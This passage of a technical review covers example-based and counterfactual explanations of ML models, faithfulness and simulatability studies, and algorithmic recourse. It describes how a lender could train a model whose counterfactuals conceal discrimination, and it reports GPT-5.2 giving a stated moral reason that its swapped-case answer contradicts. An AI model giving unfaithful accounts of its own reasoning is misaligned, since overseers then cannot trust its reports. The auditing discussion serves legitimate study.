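Case B (income 45, debt 7) is 5.8 from the query by Euclidean distance, and Q is 10 away. Suppose the density is only 0.2 on the way to B, which gives that route a weighted length of 1.61 × 5.8 = 9.4. Suppose another past applicant earned 45 and owed 10, and the density is 0.6 on both steps of the route through that person to Q. Each step has a weighted length of 0.51 × 5, for a total of 5.1, so FACE chooses Q although B is closer. Q also matches the generated counterfactual with an income of 50, but the files won't always contain such a match.

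Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE only on a toy dataset and on two handwritten zeros, which it turned into eights through a series of other zeros. Even on the toy data, it produced some bad counterfactuals when they loosened its settings. A route through dense data is also weak evidence that anyone can follow it, because each point along it is a different person. If some applicants earn 40, others 45 and others 50, that doesn't mean any of them got a raise.

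The map can also become very large. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports that a common version of FACE needs memory proportional to the square of the number of cases. For 100,000 past applicants, that is ten billion entries. The paper's experiments therefore used only a sample of cases. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) develops the same idea with a continuous path, adding up how improbable each small stretch is.

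### FCx and feasible counterfactuals

More recently, *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) trains a variational autoencoder to generate counterfactuals. This network compresses an input into a short list of numbers, then expands the list into a counterfactual of that input. The training combines seven penalties, including those for distance from the input, failure to change the decision, the number of features changed and isolation from other cases.

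Two of the penalties, the hard and soft constraints, concern feasibility. Hard constraints are rules that people write down, for example that age can't fall, or that anyone who gains a degree must also get older. Soft constraints come from a program that looks for causal links in the data, and they discourage counterfactuals in which unlinked features change together or linked ones don't. Features such as race stay fixed.

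The table gives the percentage of counterfactuals that met the hard constraints on three of the four datasets, with results for an earlier method by Mahajan and colleagues that also enforces constraints. Adult and Folktables are both US census data and use the two rules above. The law school rules concern entrance exam scores and the tier of the school.

| Dataset | One-feature rule: FCx | One-feature rule: Mahajan | Two-feature rule: FCx | Two-feature rule: Mahajan |
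|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 74.9 | 65.4 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| Law school | 93.3 | 88.6 | 94.6 | 75.5 |
| Folktables | 91.0 | 81.3 | 84.3 | 68.0 |

All of FCx's counterfactuals changed the decision. On a fourth dataset, also from the census, 90.8% met the two-feature rule. The soft constraints seem to help, since adding them raised that share by 2 percentage points on Adult and 13 on Folktables.

Markou and colleagues' method doesn't always produce feasible counterfactuals, though they describe it as "guaranteeing feasibility". On the Adult dataset, a quarter of the counterfactuals broke the rule that a person's age can't decrease, which a program could enforce by rejecting any lower age. A condition in an integer program can rule out such violations, while a penalty during training only makes them less common.

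On Folktables, the version of Mahajan's method with the two-feature rule changed fewer features, stayed closer to the query and produced less isolated cases than FCx, although Markou and colleagues say that FCx beat Mahajan's method on every measure. FCx's counterfactuals aren't especially sparse. On Adult, they changed more than 4.5 of the nine features on average.

DiCE and FACE met the one-feature rule on the Adult dataset 12% and 32% of the time, respectively. Both can accept such rules from a user, so they may have scored low because nobody supplied any.

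### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Finding one can be the same calculation as finding a counterfactual. DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers, looks for the smallest change that alters the classification, which Wachter and colleagues call "a counterfactual by a different name". At each step, it adds

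−f(x)∇f / ‖∇f‖²

to the input, where f(x) is the score measured from the boundary and ∇f lists how the score responds to each feature. For the applicant, f(x) is −10 and ∇f is (1, −2), whose squared length is 5. The step is therefore (2, −4), which leads to an income of 42 and a debt of 6, exactly the Euclidean counterfactual.

In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) tried to prove this match for any model that is close to linear around the query. They multiply the distance term by λ, so a smaller λ brings the score closer to the target. Their formula for the λ at which the two methods agree appears to be wrong. For the loan model it gives λ = 1.25, and the search would then stop at a score of 28. The main result still holds, because the methods do agree as λ approaches zero.

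Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples can come from the same calculation, but *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, distinguishes them by their aims. Attackers want a change that nobody notices, often a tiny one in every pixel, while an explanation should change a few features that people can see. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats the two as formally equivalent and attributes the difference to meaning, because a person understands "income" but not the brightness of one pixel.

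In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) argues that neither the user's aim nor the use of meaningful features is enough to distinguish the two. A loan applicant might want a counterfactual in order to deceive the lender, and researchers also build attacks on data with meaningful features. He proposes that an adversarial example has to be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual can be classified rightly or wrongly. A classifier that is always right would therefore have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals. For example, the closest image to a given 3 that it classifies differently might be a 9.

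By this test, nobody can tell from the loan model alone whether an income of 42 and a debt of 6 is an adversarial example. The model approves people with those finances, which is a mistake only if they don't repay their loans. The lender would need repayment records to find out.

Freiesleben also regards closeness as more important for counterfactuals than for attacks. An attack works even if a smaller change would have been enough, but an explanation with unnecessary changes is misleading. In his example, a loan model ignores gender, but the counterfactual changes the applicant from a woman to a man along with other features. She would wrongly conclude that gender had affected the decision.

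For photographs, a search for the closest counterfactual usually finds an adversarial example, because small pixel changes easily produce images unlike any in the model's training data.

### Changing the input or changing the world

"If you had earned 50, you would have got the loan" sounds like a claim about the applicant's life. According to the philosopher David Lewis, such a sentence is true if the applicant gets the loan in the possible world most like ours in which they earned 50. The computer scientist Judea Pearl would evaluate it with equations that describe how each thing depends on others, setting income to 50 and recalculating everything that depends on it.

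A counterfactual explanation changes only the numbers that go into the model. Suppose that people who earn 10 more tend to take on 3 more in debt as a result. If the applicant had earned 50, the debt would have been 13 and the score 24, so the lender would still have refused. The explanation is correct about the model but wrong about what would have happened to this person. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) makes the same point about DiCE, which uses the trained model's outputs rather than the process that produced the data.

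Wachter and colleagues chose this approach deliberately. They give the example of someone who trusts people more for being Capricorns. "If you weren't a Capricorn, he wouldn't trust you" can be true even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty, because it describes his beliefs. They also argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public.

Changing one input alone is also the right test for a clerical error. If a clerk typed a debt of 10 instead of 5, correcting the record changes only that number, and the counterfactual correctly shows that the applicant should have got the loan. Someone deciding whether to ask for a raise needs the causal version, because a raise may change other inputs too.

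### Who chooses among the counterfactuals

With the MADs from A to D, an income of 50 and a debt of 5 tie as the closest counterfactual, so a random starting point could decide which one the applicant sees. Whoever runs the program chooses the distance, the features that can change and the other settings. A lender that would rather not discuss how heavily it weighs debt could choose a distance that always favours changes to income and still give only true explanations.

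The applicant would then have no reason to think that paying off 5 of debt would work as well as earning 10 more. The explanation also wouldn't show that the model gives debt twice the weight of income.

A single counterfactual can hide discrimination too. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race, which is evidence that the model uses race. Those for white students didn't, although the same model made all the predictions. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual with race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. Fixing race, as FCx does, makes sense when advising an applicant, who can't change it, but it would prevent an auditor from seeing any effect of race in the results.

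Wachter et al. and Mothilal et al. both recommend showing several counterfactuals. This gives the applicant a better chance of finding a useful one, but someone still has to choose which to show. DiCE's results also show that some counterfactuals in a varied set can be much less useful than others. For an unmarried 22-year-old woman who had finished high school and was predicted to have a low income, one alternative was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Another was a self-employed 34-year-old with a doctorate. An auditor might learn something from the first about how the model uses sex and marital status, but the woman couldn't act on it.

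A short list also cannot cover every possibility, since a counterfactual could change any of 255 combinations of the eight features in that dataset. It is also uncertain whether people benefit from variety. Mothilal and colleagues hope that they do, based on studies of search engines and recommendation systems. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) notes that a set of counterfactuals offers people several ways to reach their goal only if they understand it properly, and proposes having a language model explain it.

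The applicant could make some of the choices instead. DiCE accepts limits on each feature and weights for how hard each is to change. FACE can remove steps that a person rules out, such as getting divorced. This works best if the person can keep asking for new counterfactuals, since few people know their limits before they have seen the options. But a lender may not want to answer many requests, because each answer reveals a point on the boundary. If the applicant knew that the loan model's boundary was straight, two counterfactuals, one with an income of 50 and the other with a debt of 5, would be enough to work out the whole rule.

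## What a case tells people about a decision

A similar past case or a counterfactual can be accurate and still give someone the wrong idea of the model. The case has to reflect how the model decides, and the person has to draw the right conclusion from it. Researchers can check how well a case reflects the model by running the model many times, but they need experiments with people to find out what someone learns from the case.

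### Consistency and sufficiency

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* divides faithfulness into two properties. An explanation is consistent if all the inputs that receive it also get the same decision. It is sufficient if the model makes the same decision wherever the explanation applies, even for inputs that received a different explanation. Both are probabilities:

consistency = Pr(f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ has the same explanation as x)

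sufficiency = Pr(f(x′) = f(x), given that the explanation of x also applies to x′)

Here f is the model's decision, x is the query and x′ is a random input of the kind that occurs in practice.

The small branch, whose files hold only P (income 41, debt 14, refused) and Q (income 50, debt 10, approved), shows each applicant the closer case. Someone who earns 42 and owes 6 is closer to P (distance 8.1) than to Q (distance 8.9), but scores 30 and gets the loan. If the branch shows P to ten typical applicants and the model refuses eight of them, the consistency is 0.8 for each refused applicant and 0.2 for each approved one, which averages 0.68 over the ten.

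The branch could raise this consistency to 1 by showing only neighbours that received the same decision as the query. It would then show P only to refused applicants. But the consistency would come from the selection rule, and P would be no better a guide to the model's decisions on nearby cases.

Sufficiency depends on which applicants P applies to. These could be everyone whose nearest stored case is P, though nobody can check that without seeing the files, or everyone within a set distance of P. The decision boundary is 7.6 away from P, so the model refuses everyone within 5 of P, including the query, and the sufficiency is 1. If the distance is raised to 10, the group includes Q and other approved applicants, and the sufficiency falls.

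If a counterfactual really is the closest one, the model refuses every application closer to the query. By Euclidean distance, the closest counterfactual has an income of 42 and a debt of 6, which is 4.5 from the query. The model refuses every application within a circle of that radius around the query, so the sufficiency is 1. Case B, the nearest approved application in the lender's original files, is 5.8 away. Presenting B as the closest would wrongly imply that the model refuses everything within 5.8 of the query. About 7% of that larger circle is on the approved side of the boundary, so the sufficiency would be 0.93 if applicants were spread evenly over the circle.

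Consistency can't test a counterfactual when there are only two possible decisions. An approved application can be a counterfactual only for refused ones, so everyone who receives it as an explanation was refused.

These properties can also be impossible to measure from outside. If every applicant gets a different counterfactual, an auditor has no repeated explanations to compare. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* proves that a perfectly faithful explainer and one with a faithfulness score of 0.5 can then look identical on any finite sample. Even when explanations repeat, measuring faithfulness can require a lot of data. For a decision tree with 2,048 possible explanations, all perfectly faithful, the faithfulness estimate took 4,300 records to reach 0.9.

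One remedy is to simplify the explanations until the same ones recur across applicants, for example by recording only "higher income" or "lower debt". The auditor can then measure faithfulness, but only for explanations vaguer than those the applicants received. The result also applies only to the population sampled, so a branch with different applicants would need its own test.

### Can people predict the model?

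A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs. An applicant who concluded from P that an income of about 40 is too low would wrongly expect the model to refuse someone who earns 42 and owes 6.

Many studies measure satisfaction, trust or task accuracy instead of whether people can predict the model's decisions. Satisfaction is how much people like an explanation, trust is how willing they are to rely on the model, and task accuracy is how often their own answers are correct. A loan officer could predict all of a bad model's decisions and distrust it for that reason. The 2016 pilot study of prototypes and criticisms measured task accuracy, while HIVE and the test of feature-guided neighbours mostly measured whether people could tell right classifications from wrong ones.

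Hase and Bansal (2020) tested simulatability directly in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The predictions were about models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or people's incomes as above or below $50,000.

In one test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other test, students saw an input, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The model was right on only half of the original inputs, so students couldn't succeed just by working out the correct answer.

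Each explanation was a set of LIME feature scores, a rule from the Anchor method, the most similar prototype, a series of edits leading to a counterfactual, or a combination of all four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. Average accuracy without explanations was 69.7% on new inputs and 63.1% on altered ones.

| Explanation | New inputs | Altered inputs |
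|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 (±9.1) | +5.3 (±10.6) |
| Anchor rule | +0.9 (±10.5) | +5.7 (±7.9) |
| Prototype | −2.6 (±9.6) | +9.5 (±8.6) |
| Edits to a counterfactual | −0.9 (±11.9) | +2.5 (±11.6) |
| Combination | −2.1 (±8.5) | +7.4 (±9.4) |

Prototypes on altered inputs gave the only statistically significant gain in the table. With ten comparisons, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one such result even if no explanation worked. The prototypes also came with a predicted score and up to six important features, so the gain may not be due to the case alone. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by dataset instead, the only clear gain was 11.3 points, for LIME on the income data.

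Prototypes may have failed to help students with new inputs partly because the students had to rely on memory. They couldn't look back at the examples while predicting the model's output, and some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned. In the altered-input test, they could see the explanation. A prototype may help someone compare two cases side by side without teaching them a rule they can use later.

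The counterfactual edits had little effect in either test, although the margins of error are wide enough that the tests could have missed a useful one. In one failure, replacing "bittersweet" with "teary" and changing a few other words in a review turned the model's prediction negative. The explanation showed a different set of edits that also turned the prediction negative, and it was hard to tell whether the two sets had anything in common that affected the prediction.

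### Neighbours and heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without special training to judge whether an image classifier's label was right. Half worked with ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, and half with photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw one of three kinds of heatmap, and others also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class.

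Each collection had equal numbers of correctly classified, misclassified and adversarial images, so two thirds of the labels were wrong.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
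| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown neighbours scored 3.5 points higher than people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps (about half a standard deviation). A heatmap that marked the most prominent object, regardless of what the classifier did, was about as useful as Grad-CAM. On dog images, showing neighbours lowered accuracy by 4.5 points compared with no explanation (about 0.4 standard deviations). Someone who rejected every dog label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group did.

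Before each question, every participant, including those who saw no explanation, saw a short definition of the predicted class and three random images that the classifier had correctly put in it. The study therefore tests what nearest neighbours add to a few typical cases, and it may underestimate the value of showing cases at all.

Eleven machine learning researchers also did the ImageNet task. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. The difference is in the same direction as in the main study, but the groups are tiny.

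### When examples make wrong answers convincing

The neighbours came only from the predicted class, so they helped people spot a mistake when that class looked different from the photograph. When the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. But when it labelled a Gordon setter as a mountain dog, the neighbours looked almost the same as the setter, and most people don't know enough about breeds to notice the mistake.

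The classifier mislabelled all of the adversarial dog photographs, and both neighbours and heatmaps tended to make people agree with its labels. People did best when they saw only the confidence score. HIVE found a similar problem with prototypes.

Yet neighbours gave the best results on ordinary dog photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the photographs by how often each kind occurs in the dataset, people shown neighbours reached 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for a program that accepted labels above a fixed confidence. The classifier labelled about 71% of the dog photographs correctly and with high confidence.

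These results are consistent with each other if explanations make people more likely to accept a label. Nguyen and colleagues found this effect for every kind of explanation except the heatmap that ignored the classifier. Accepting more labels improves accuracy when most of them are right and reduces it when most are wrong. So an explanation can look helpful in a study where the model is usually right, even if people have not become better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

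### Real examples, cleaned-up examples and rules

*Example or Prototype?* (Obermair, Fuchs and colleagues, 2022) compared real cases with artificial ones. Seventy-five students and research staff classified heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal and sorted artificial machine signals. For each class, they saw two explanatory signals. These were either real recordings, prototypes from a network that learns them while learning to classify, or prototypes from a separate network that compresses signals and rebuilds them without much of the noise.

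The study measured how often people chose the same label as the model, which makes it a test of simulatability. People agreed with the model 79.3% of the time when they saw the rebuilt prototypes, 73.8% with the real examples and 67.2% with the other prototypes. Real examples contain noise as well as the pattern that matters, and a viewer may not know which is which.

The difference between the first two figures is less certain than it looks. Obermair and colleagues report margins of error of 2.2 and 2.4 points, but they analysed 2,190 answers, or about 730 per method, which would give margins of about 3 points and make the two ranges overlap slightly. They also excluded participants who scored below chance, and the study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether any of the signals helped. The model was right on 99.9% of the artificial signals, so anyone who learned to sort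 them correctly would almost always have matched its answers without learning anything else about the model.

Rules are another alternative to cases. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared the two in a system that gives advice on managing diabetes. The study measured how well people understood the system, how persuasive they found it and how well they did the task. According to a set of online notes on the paper, rules helped people identify the factor that decided the advice, but neither rules nor examples taught them to predict the system's behaviour.

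That would make sense for the loan model. "We refused you because your debt was above 5" tells the applicant the deciding feature, which they would otherwise have to work out by comparing cases. But the threshold of 5 holds only for an income of 40, so the applicant still couldn't predict the decision for someone who earns 60.

The results of more recent experiments partly match the earlier ones. Ford and Keane (2025) also found that typical images helped people more than the closest ones did, though the task was to spot errors. In Vamshi and Yang's 2026 driving study, prototypes improved people's judgments about new situations, though all of these were dangerous. Hase and Bansal had found no such gain on new inputs.

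### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Researchers often measure understanding by asking people whether they understand. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questionnaire items such as "Explanations are easily understandable". It also lists a more demanding measure, the difference between each feature's actual importance in the model and the importance people assign to it after seeing the explanation.

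Hase and Bansal asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings were a poor guide to whether the students then predicted the model correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. On the income data, the combined explanation had the second-highest average rating, 5.1, but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

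A person can judge whether an explanation sounds reasonable without knowing which details matter to the model. The applicant would probably give P a good rating, even though P makes them likely to ignore debt and so make wrong predictions.

### Counterfactuals that hide unequal treatment

Everything so far assumes the lender wants to explain its model honestly. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed how a dishonest lender could train a model whose counterfactuals are easier for one group to achieve, while appearing to treat everyone alike.

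An auditor may find that refused men and women are, on average, about equally far from their counterfactuals, even if the model requires larger changes from one group. This can happen because step-by-step searches, such as Wachter and colleagues' method and DiCE, can miss the closest counterfactual. A lender can design the model so that a search from an applicant's true record finds a distant counterfactual, while a search from a slightly altered record finds a nearby one.

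The first stage of training finds a small alteration and fits an accurate model that comes close to approving men's records once they are altered. The second stage keeps the alteration fixed and adjusts the model further, so that searches from the true records give men and women counterfactuals at similar distances, while searches from the altered records give men much closer ones.

A lender's model might appear to require both men and women to earn 10 more, but require only 1 more of a man if the lender alters his age before running the search. In one example, changing a man's age by half a year was enough to lower the requirement. In tests with four search methods on data about loans and violent crime, such alterations made the counterfactuals 2 to 20 times closer without reducing the model's accuracy.

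Each of these counterfactuals would change the decision, but it is false that no closer application would, as they imply. Sufficiency tests this implied claim. In the example, an approved application lies very near the man's record, well inside the circle that the longer counterfactual implies contains only refusals. However, if the approved area is small, few random applications will fall in it, so the measured sufficiency may still be almost 1.

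An auditor who can run the model has better options, such as repeating each search from several slightly different starting points. A large change in the answer is a warning sign. Slack and colleagues found that adding noise to the starting point, limiting the features that the search may change, or using a simpler model could make the explanations more robust. This trick would not work on the original loan model, because with a linear score every search has the same best answer wherever it starts, apart from ties.

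The auditor could also use a method that doesn't search step by step, such as FACE, or an integer program that proves no closer counterfactual exists. Comparing the counterfactuals that applicants received with the auditor's own results for the same records would also help. If a lender secretly altered men's ages before the search, the auditor couldn't reproduce those men's counterfactuals from their true ages.

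### Testing a language model's account of itself

Language models can explain their answers in words, and researchers can use altered cases to test those explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to answer questions and explain their answers. Most questions required a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and some were moral dilemmas.

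Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers. Each saw a question, the first model's answer and a similar question, usually based on a real record that differed in one or two features. It predicted the first model's answer to the similar question, both with and without the explanation. There were 7,000 pairs of questions. The measure, normalized simulatability gain, is

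(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain from an explanation is the share of an observer's errors that it removes. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, errors fall from 30% to 20%, a gain of 33%. The observer already has a similar case and the model's decision on it, so the gain measures what the explanation adds to an example.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with average gains of 11% to 37%. In absolute terms, the observers' accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The gain ranged by subject from 6% on the moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

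An explanation can help people predict a model's answers without describing how the model works. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, notes that if a model usually answers correctly, an explanation method that uses no information about its internals could still help people predict it. For example, an explanation of why a patient probably has heart disease would help people predict the answer of any competent model.

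Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher in normalized gain, which is some evidence that a model has information about itself that other models lack. However, the substitutes provided about nine tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit didn't depend on that information.

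The observers were also language models, so people might learn more or less from the same explanations. Explanations that help on average can still fail seriously in some cases. For the ten models with published figures, between 6% and 15% of explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, and its stated reason was that, with equal numbers on each side, it would avoid taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, which would kill the men.

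## Recourse and the actions open to a person

A refused applicant may care less about understanding the model than about getting the loan next time, and Wachter and colleagues intended counterfactuals partly to help with this. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a fixed model's decision by altering actionable features, meaning those the person can do something about.

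Suppose the lender tells the applicant, who earns 40 and owes 10, to raise their income to 50. The advice depends on this argument:

1. The model approves an income of 50 with a debt of 10.
2. The applicant can raise their income to 50.
3. Nothing else that the model uses will change as a result.
4. So the applicant should raise their income to 50.

Anyone who can run the model can check its decision on an income of 50. But the applicant will probably assume that 55 would also be enough, which is true of the loan model but not of some others. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes a borrower who was using 99% of their available credit. The model in that example was built with XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it. It would approve this borrower only if they were using between 65.1% and 67.7%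 of their credit, or less than 50.4%. If the borrower was told to reach 66% and got down to 55%, they would be refused again.

### What the applicant can change

Ustun and colleagues present a method for linear models that lets a user specify how each feature can change. For example, age is fixed for the purpose of advice, a doctorate can be gained but not lost, and debt can move in either direction within limits. They then formulate the search for advice as an integer program.

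Take again the applicant who can't earn more than 45 or reduce the debt below 8. The program receives a list of allowed changes for each feature in whole thousands, from 0 to 5 for income and from 0 to −2 for debt, with a cost for every entry. A fixed feature has no list, and the list for a one-way feature contains changes in one direction only. The program must choose one entry from each list so that

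(change in income) − 2 × (change in debt) ≥ 10

because the applicant is 10 points short. The best choice gains only 9, and the solver's proof that no solution exists certifies that the applicant has no recourse within these limits. In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the best action or prove that there was none.

To produce several options, the program finds the easiest action, rules out actions that change the same combination of features, and searches again. Ustun and colleagues call the resulting list a flipset.

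They measure cost in percentiles, where a person's percentile is the share of people with a lower value. For auditing a model, the cost of an action is the largest percentile shift in any feature, so a cost of 0.25 means the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles. For giving advice, they want changes near the top to cost more, so they use the drop in the natural logarithm of the share of people still above. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income then costs 0.69, while moving from the 50th to the 55th costs 0.11.

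One of their audits used the records of 30,000 credit card customers. They trained several models with different penalties for using many features. A stronger penalty had little effect on accuracy, but it left more people without recourse and raised the median cost of recourse for the rest from 0.20 to 0.39. Those without recourse had none because of a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan.

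Suppose the loan model also subtracts 20 points from anyone who has ever defaulted, and someone who has defaulted can earn at most 45 points before the subtraction. Even with no debt, this person scores 25 and can never get a loan. If the lender counted only recent defaults, the person could wait until the old one no longer counted. Ustun and colleagues suggest the same change.

A linear model gives everyone recourse if people can freely change every feature it uses and it doesn't make the same decision about everybody. Lenders may be reluctant to use only such features, because those that people can't change can make a model more accurate or harder to manipulate. Whether a program finds recourse also depends on the limits set on how far each feature can change. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits, so that the program doesn't wrongly report that someone has no recourse, but loose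 limits can produce unrealistic recourse, such as raising an income from $50,000 to $1 million.

### People with no recourse

Ustun and colleagues' program treats most features as if people could change them separately, but nobody can lengthen their credit history by two years without also getting two years older. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) handles such links by listing every combination of feature values that a person could reach (the reachable set) and running the model on each one.

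The applicant who can earn 40 to 45 and owe 8 to 10 has six possible incomes and three possible debts, which makes 18 reachable applications. The loan model refuses them all. Checking every reachable application works for any model, including a neural network, because it needs only the model's decisions. A lender can also build the reachable sets once and use them to compare many models.

Reachable sets grow very quickly as features are added, so the method splits the features into groups that people can change independently and lists the combinations within each group. Its answers are certain only for features with discrete values, such as whole thousands. For continuous features, it could only sample.

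Past data can sometimes show, without any such check, that recourse exists. Suppose a person's reachable set contains 10% of the past borrowers who repaid, and the model wrongly refuses only 8% of all those who repaid. If the model refused everyone in the reachable set, it would wrongly refuse at least 10%, so it must approve at least one application that the person could reach.

Kothari and colleagues tested models on three public credit datasets, with indisputable limits on what a person can change, such as not being able to get younger. Cheon and colleagues later used the same datasets. The table gives the percentage of refused people who had no recourse.

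| Data | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost, Kothari | XGBoost, Cheon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | 22.2 | 31.3 | 22.3 | 53.1 |
| German credit | 7.4 | 28.6 | 7.1 | 11.8 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6 | 0.2 | 16.5 | 11.5 |

The two papers report the same results for logistic regression and random forests but different results for XGBoost, presumably because they fitted different versions of the model. For the home equity data, Kothari and colleagues suggest choosing XGBoost over the random forest because it is about as accurate and leaves fewer people without recourse. With Cheon and colleagues' version of XGBoost, the same reasoning would favour the random forest. A lender therefore has to audit the exact model it intends to use.

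These percentages are also minimums, because someone caring for a relative may be unable to earn more even though the limits that apply to everyone allow it.

Methods that don't account for the links between features can give impossible advice. On the home equity data, Ustun and colleagues' program gave such advice to 41.1% of the people whom logistic regression rejected. When Kothari and colleagues enforced only whole numbers and one-way changes, the program seemed to find recourse for about 99% of people, although 22.2% had none. DiCE, which generates varied sets of counterfactuals, gave impossible advice to 42.1% of the people whom XGBoost rejected. It found no recourse for another 42.7%, though about half of them had some.

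A model can leave people without recourse even when it is as accurate as possible. In an invented example from Kothari and colleagues, a lender knows only whether applicants are over 60 and whether they have applied before. The most accurate rule refuses the 42 people who fit both descriptions. None can become younger or undo an earlier application, and 15 of them would have repaid.

Kothari and colleagues argue that models used in lending and hiring should give people a way to change a decision, because a fixed refusal can shut them out of credit or work. They don't think every model should do this, since a system that removes harmful posts, for example, should be hard to get around.

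### Explanations that name features people can't use

Lenders often explain a refusal by listing the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores, but a high score doesn't show that changing the feature would help the applicant get approved. Cheon and colleagues use the term "reasons without recourse" for explanations that list features the applicant can't change to get approved.

They propose a responsiveness score instead, the share of possible changes to one feature that would get the person approved. If the applicant's income could rise to any whole number from 41 to 60, the model would approve 11 of those 20, so the score for income is 0.55. If the debt could fall to any whole number from 9 to 0, the model would approve 6 of those 10, so the score for debt is 0.6. Under the tighter limits, where income can rise only to 45 and debt can fall only to 8, both scores are 0.

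A score of 0 for every feature can mean that the person has no recourse or that they have to change several features together. The method also treats every reachable value as equally likely, though a raise of 1 is usually easier to get than a raise of 20.

Cheon and colleagues used the home equity data to examine explanations that listed four features for each person whom a logistic regression model refused. In 77.3% of the SHAP explanations and 92.7% of the LIME ones, no listed feature could change the decision by itself. These rates are high partly because only 41.0% of these people could have got approval by changing a single feature. Another 36.8% had to change at least two, and 22.2% had no recourse. Among the people whom one feature could help, the SHAP explanations included such a feature for about 55% and the LIME explanations for about 18%.

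Leaving out features that nobody can change, such as age, helps only a little. It reduced the share of SHAP explanations without a useful feature from 77.3% to 70.3%. A feature that people can generally change may still be useless to a particular person, because no value they can reach would change the model's decision.

Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people with no recourse and notifying developers or regulators instead. This would avoid giving those people false hope, but they might lose information they could use to challenge the decision. Telling them plainly that no change they could make would help seems better than telling them nothing.

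### When one change causes another

The advice to earn 50 also assumes that the applicant's debt will stay at 10, though a raise may change it. Counterfactuals ignore such effects. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) therefore propose searching for the action that takes the least effort to get approved, instead of the closest approved application.

Some researchers treat an action as an intervention in a structural causal model, a set of equations of the kind Pearl uses. The value the person chooses replaces one equation, and the others determine the effects.

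Suppose each extra unit of income lowers debt by 0.25, because people who earn more pay off some of what they owe. For this example, let the equation be

debt = 18 − 0.25 × income + u

where u covers everything else that affects a person's debt. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out u from the applicant's record. At an income of 40, the equation without u gives a debt of 8. The applicant owes 10, so u is 2.
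2. Set income to a new value, such as 46.7, and leave u alone.
3. Recalculate the debt, which becomes 18 − 11.7 + 2 = 8.3.

The new score is 46.7 − 2 × 8.3, or 30 after allowing for rounding, so the model approves the loan. The applicant needs only 6.7 more income, instead of the 10 in the counterfactual.

Other effects give very different answers. If one extra unit of income changes debt by b, the score rises by 1 − 2b.

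| Change in debt per extra unit of income | Gain in score per unit | Rise in income needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| +0.3 | 0.4 | 25 |
| +0.5 | 0 | no rise works |

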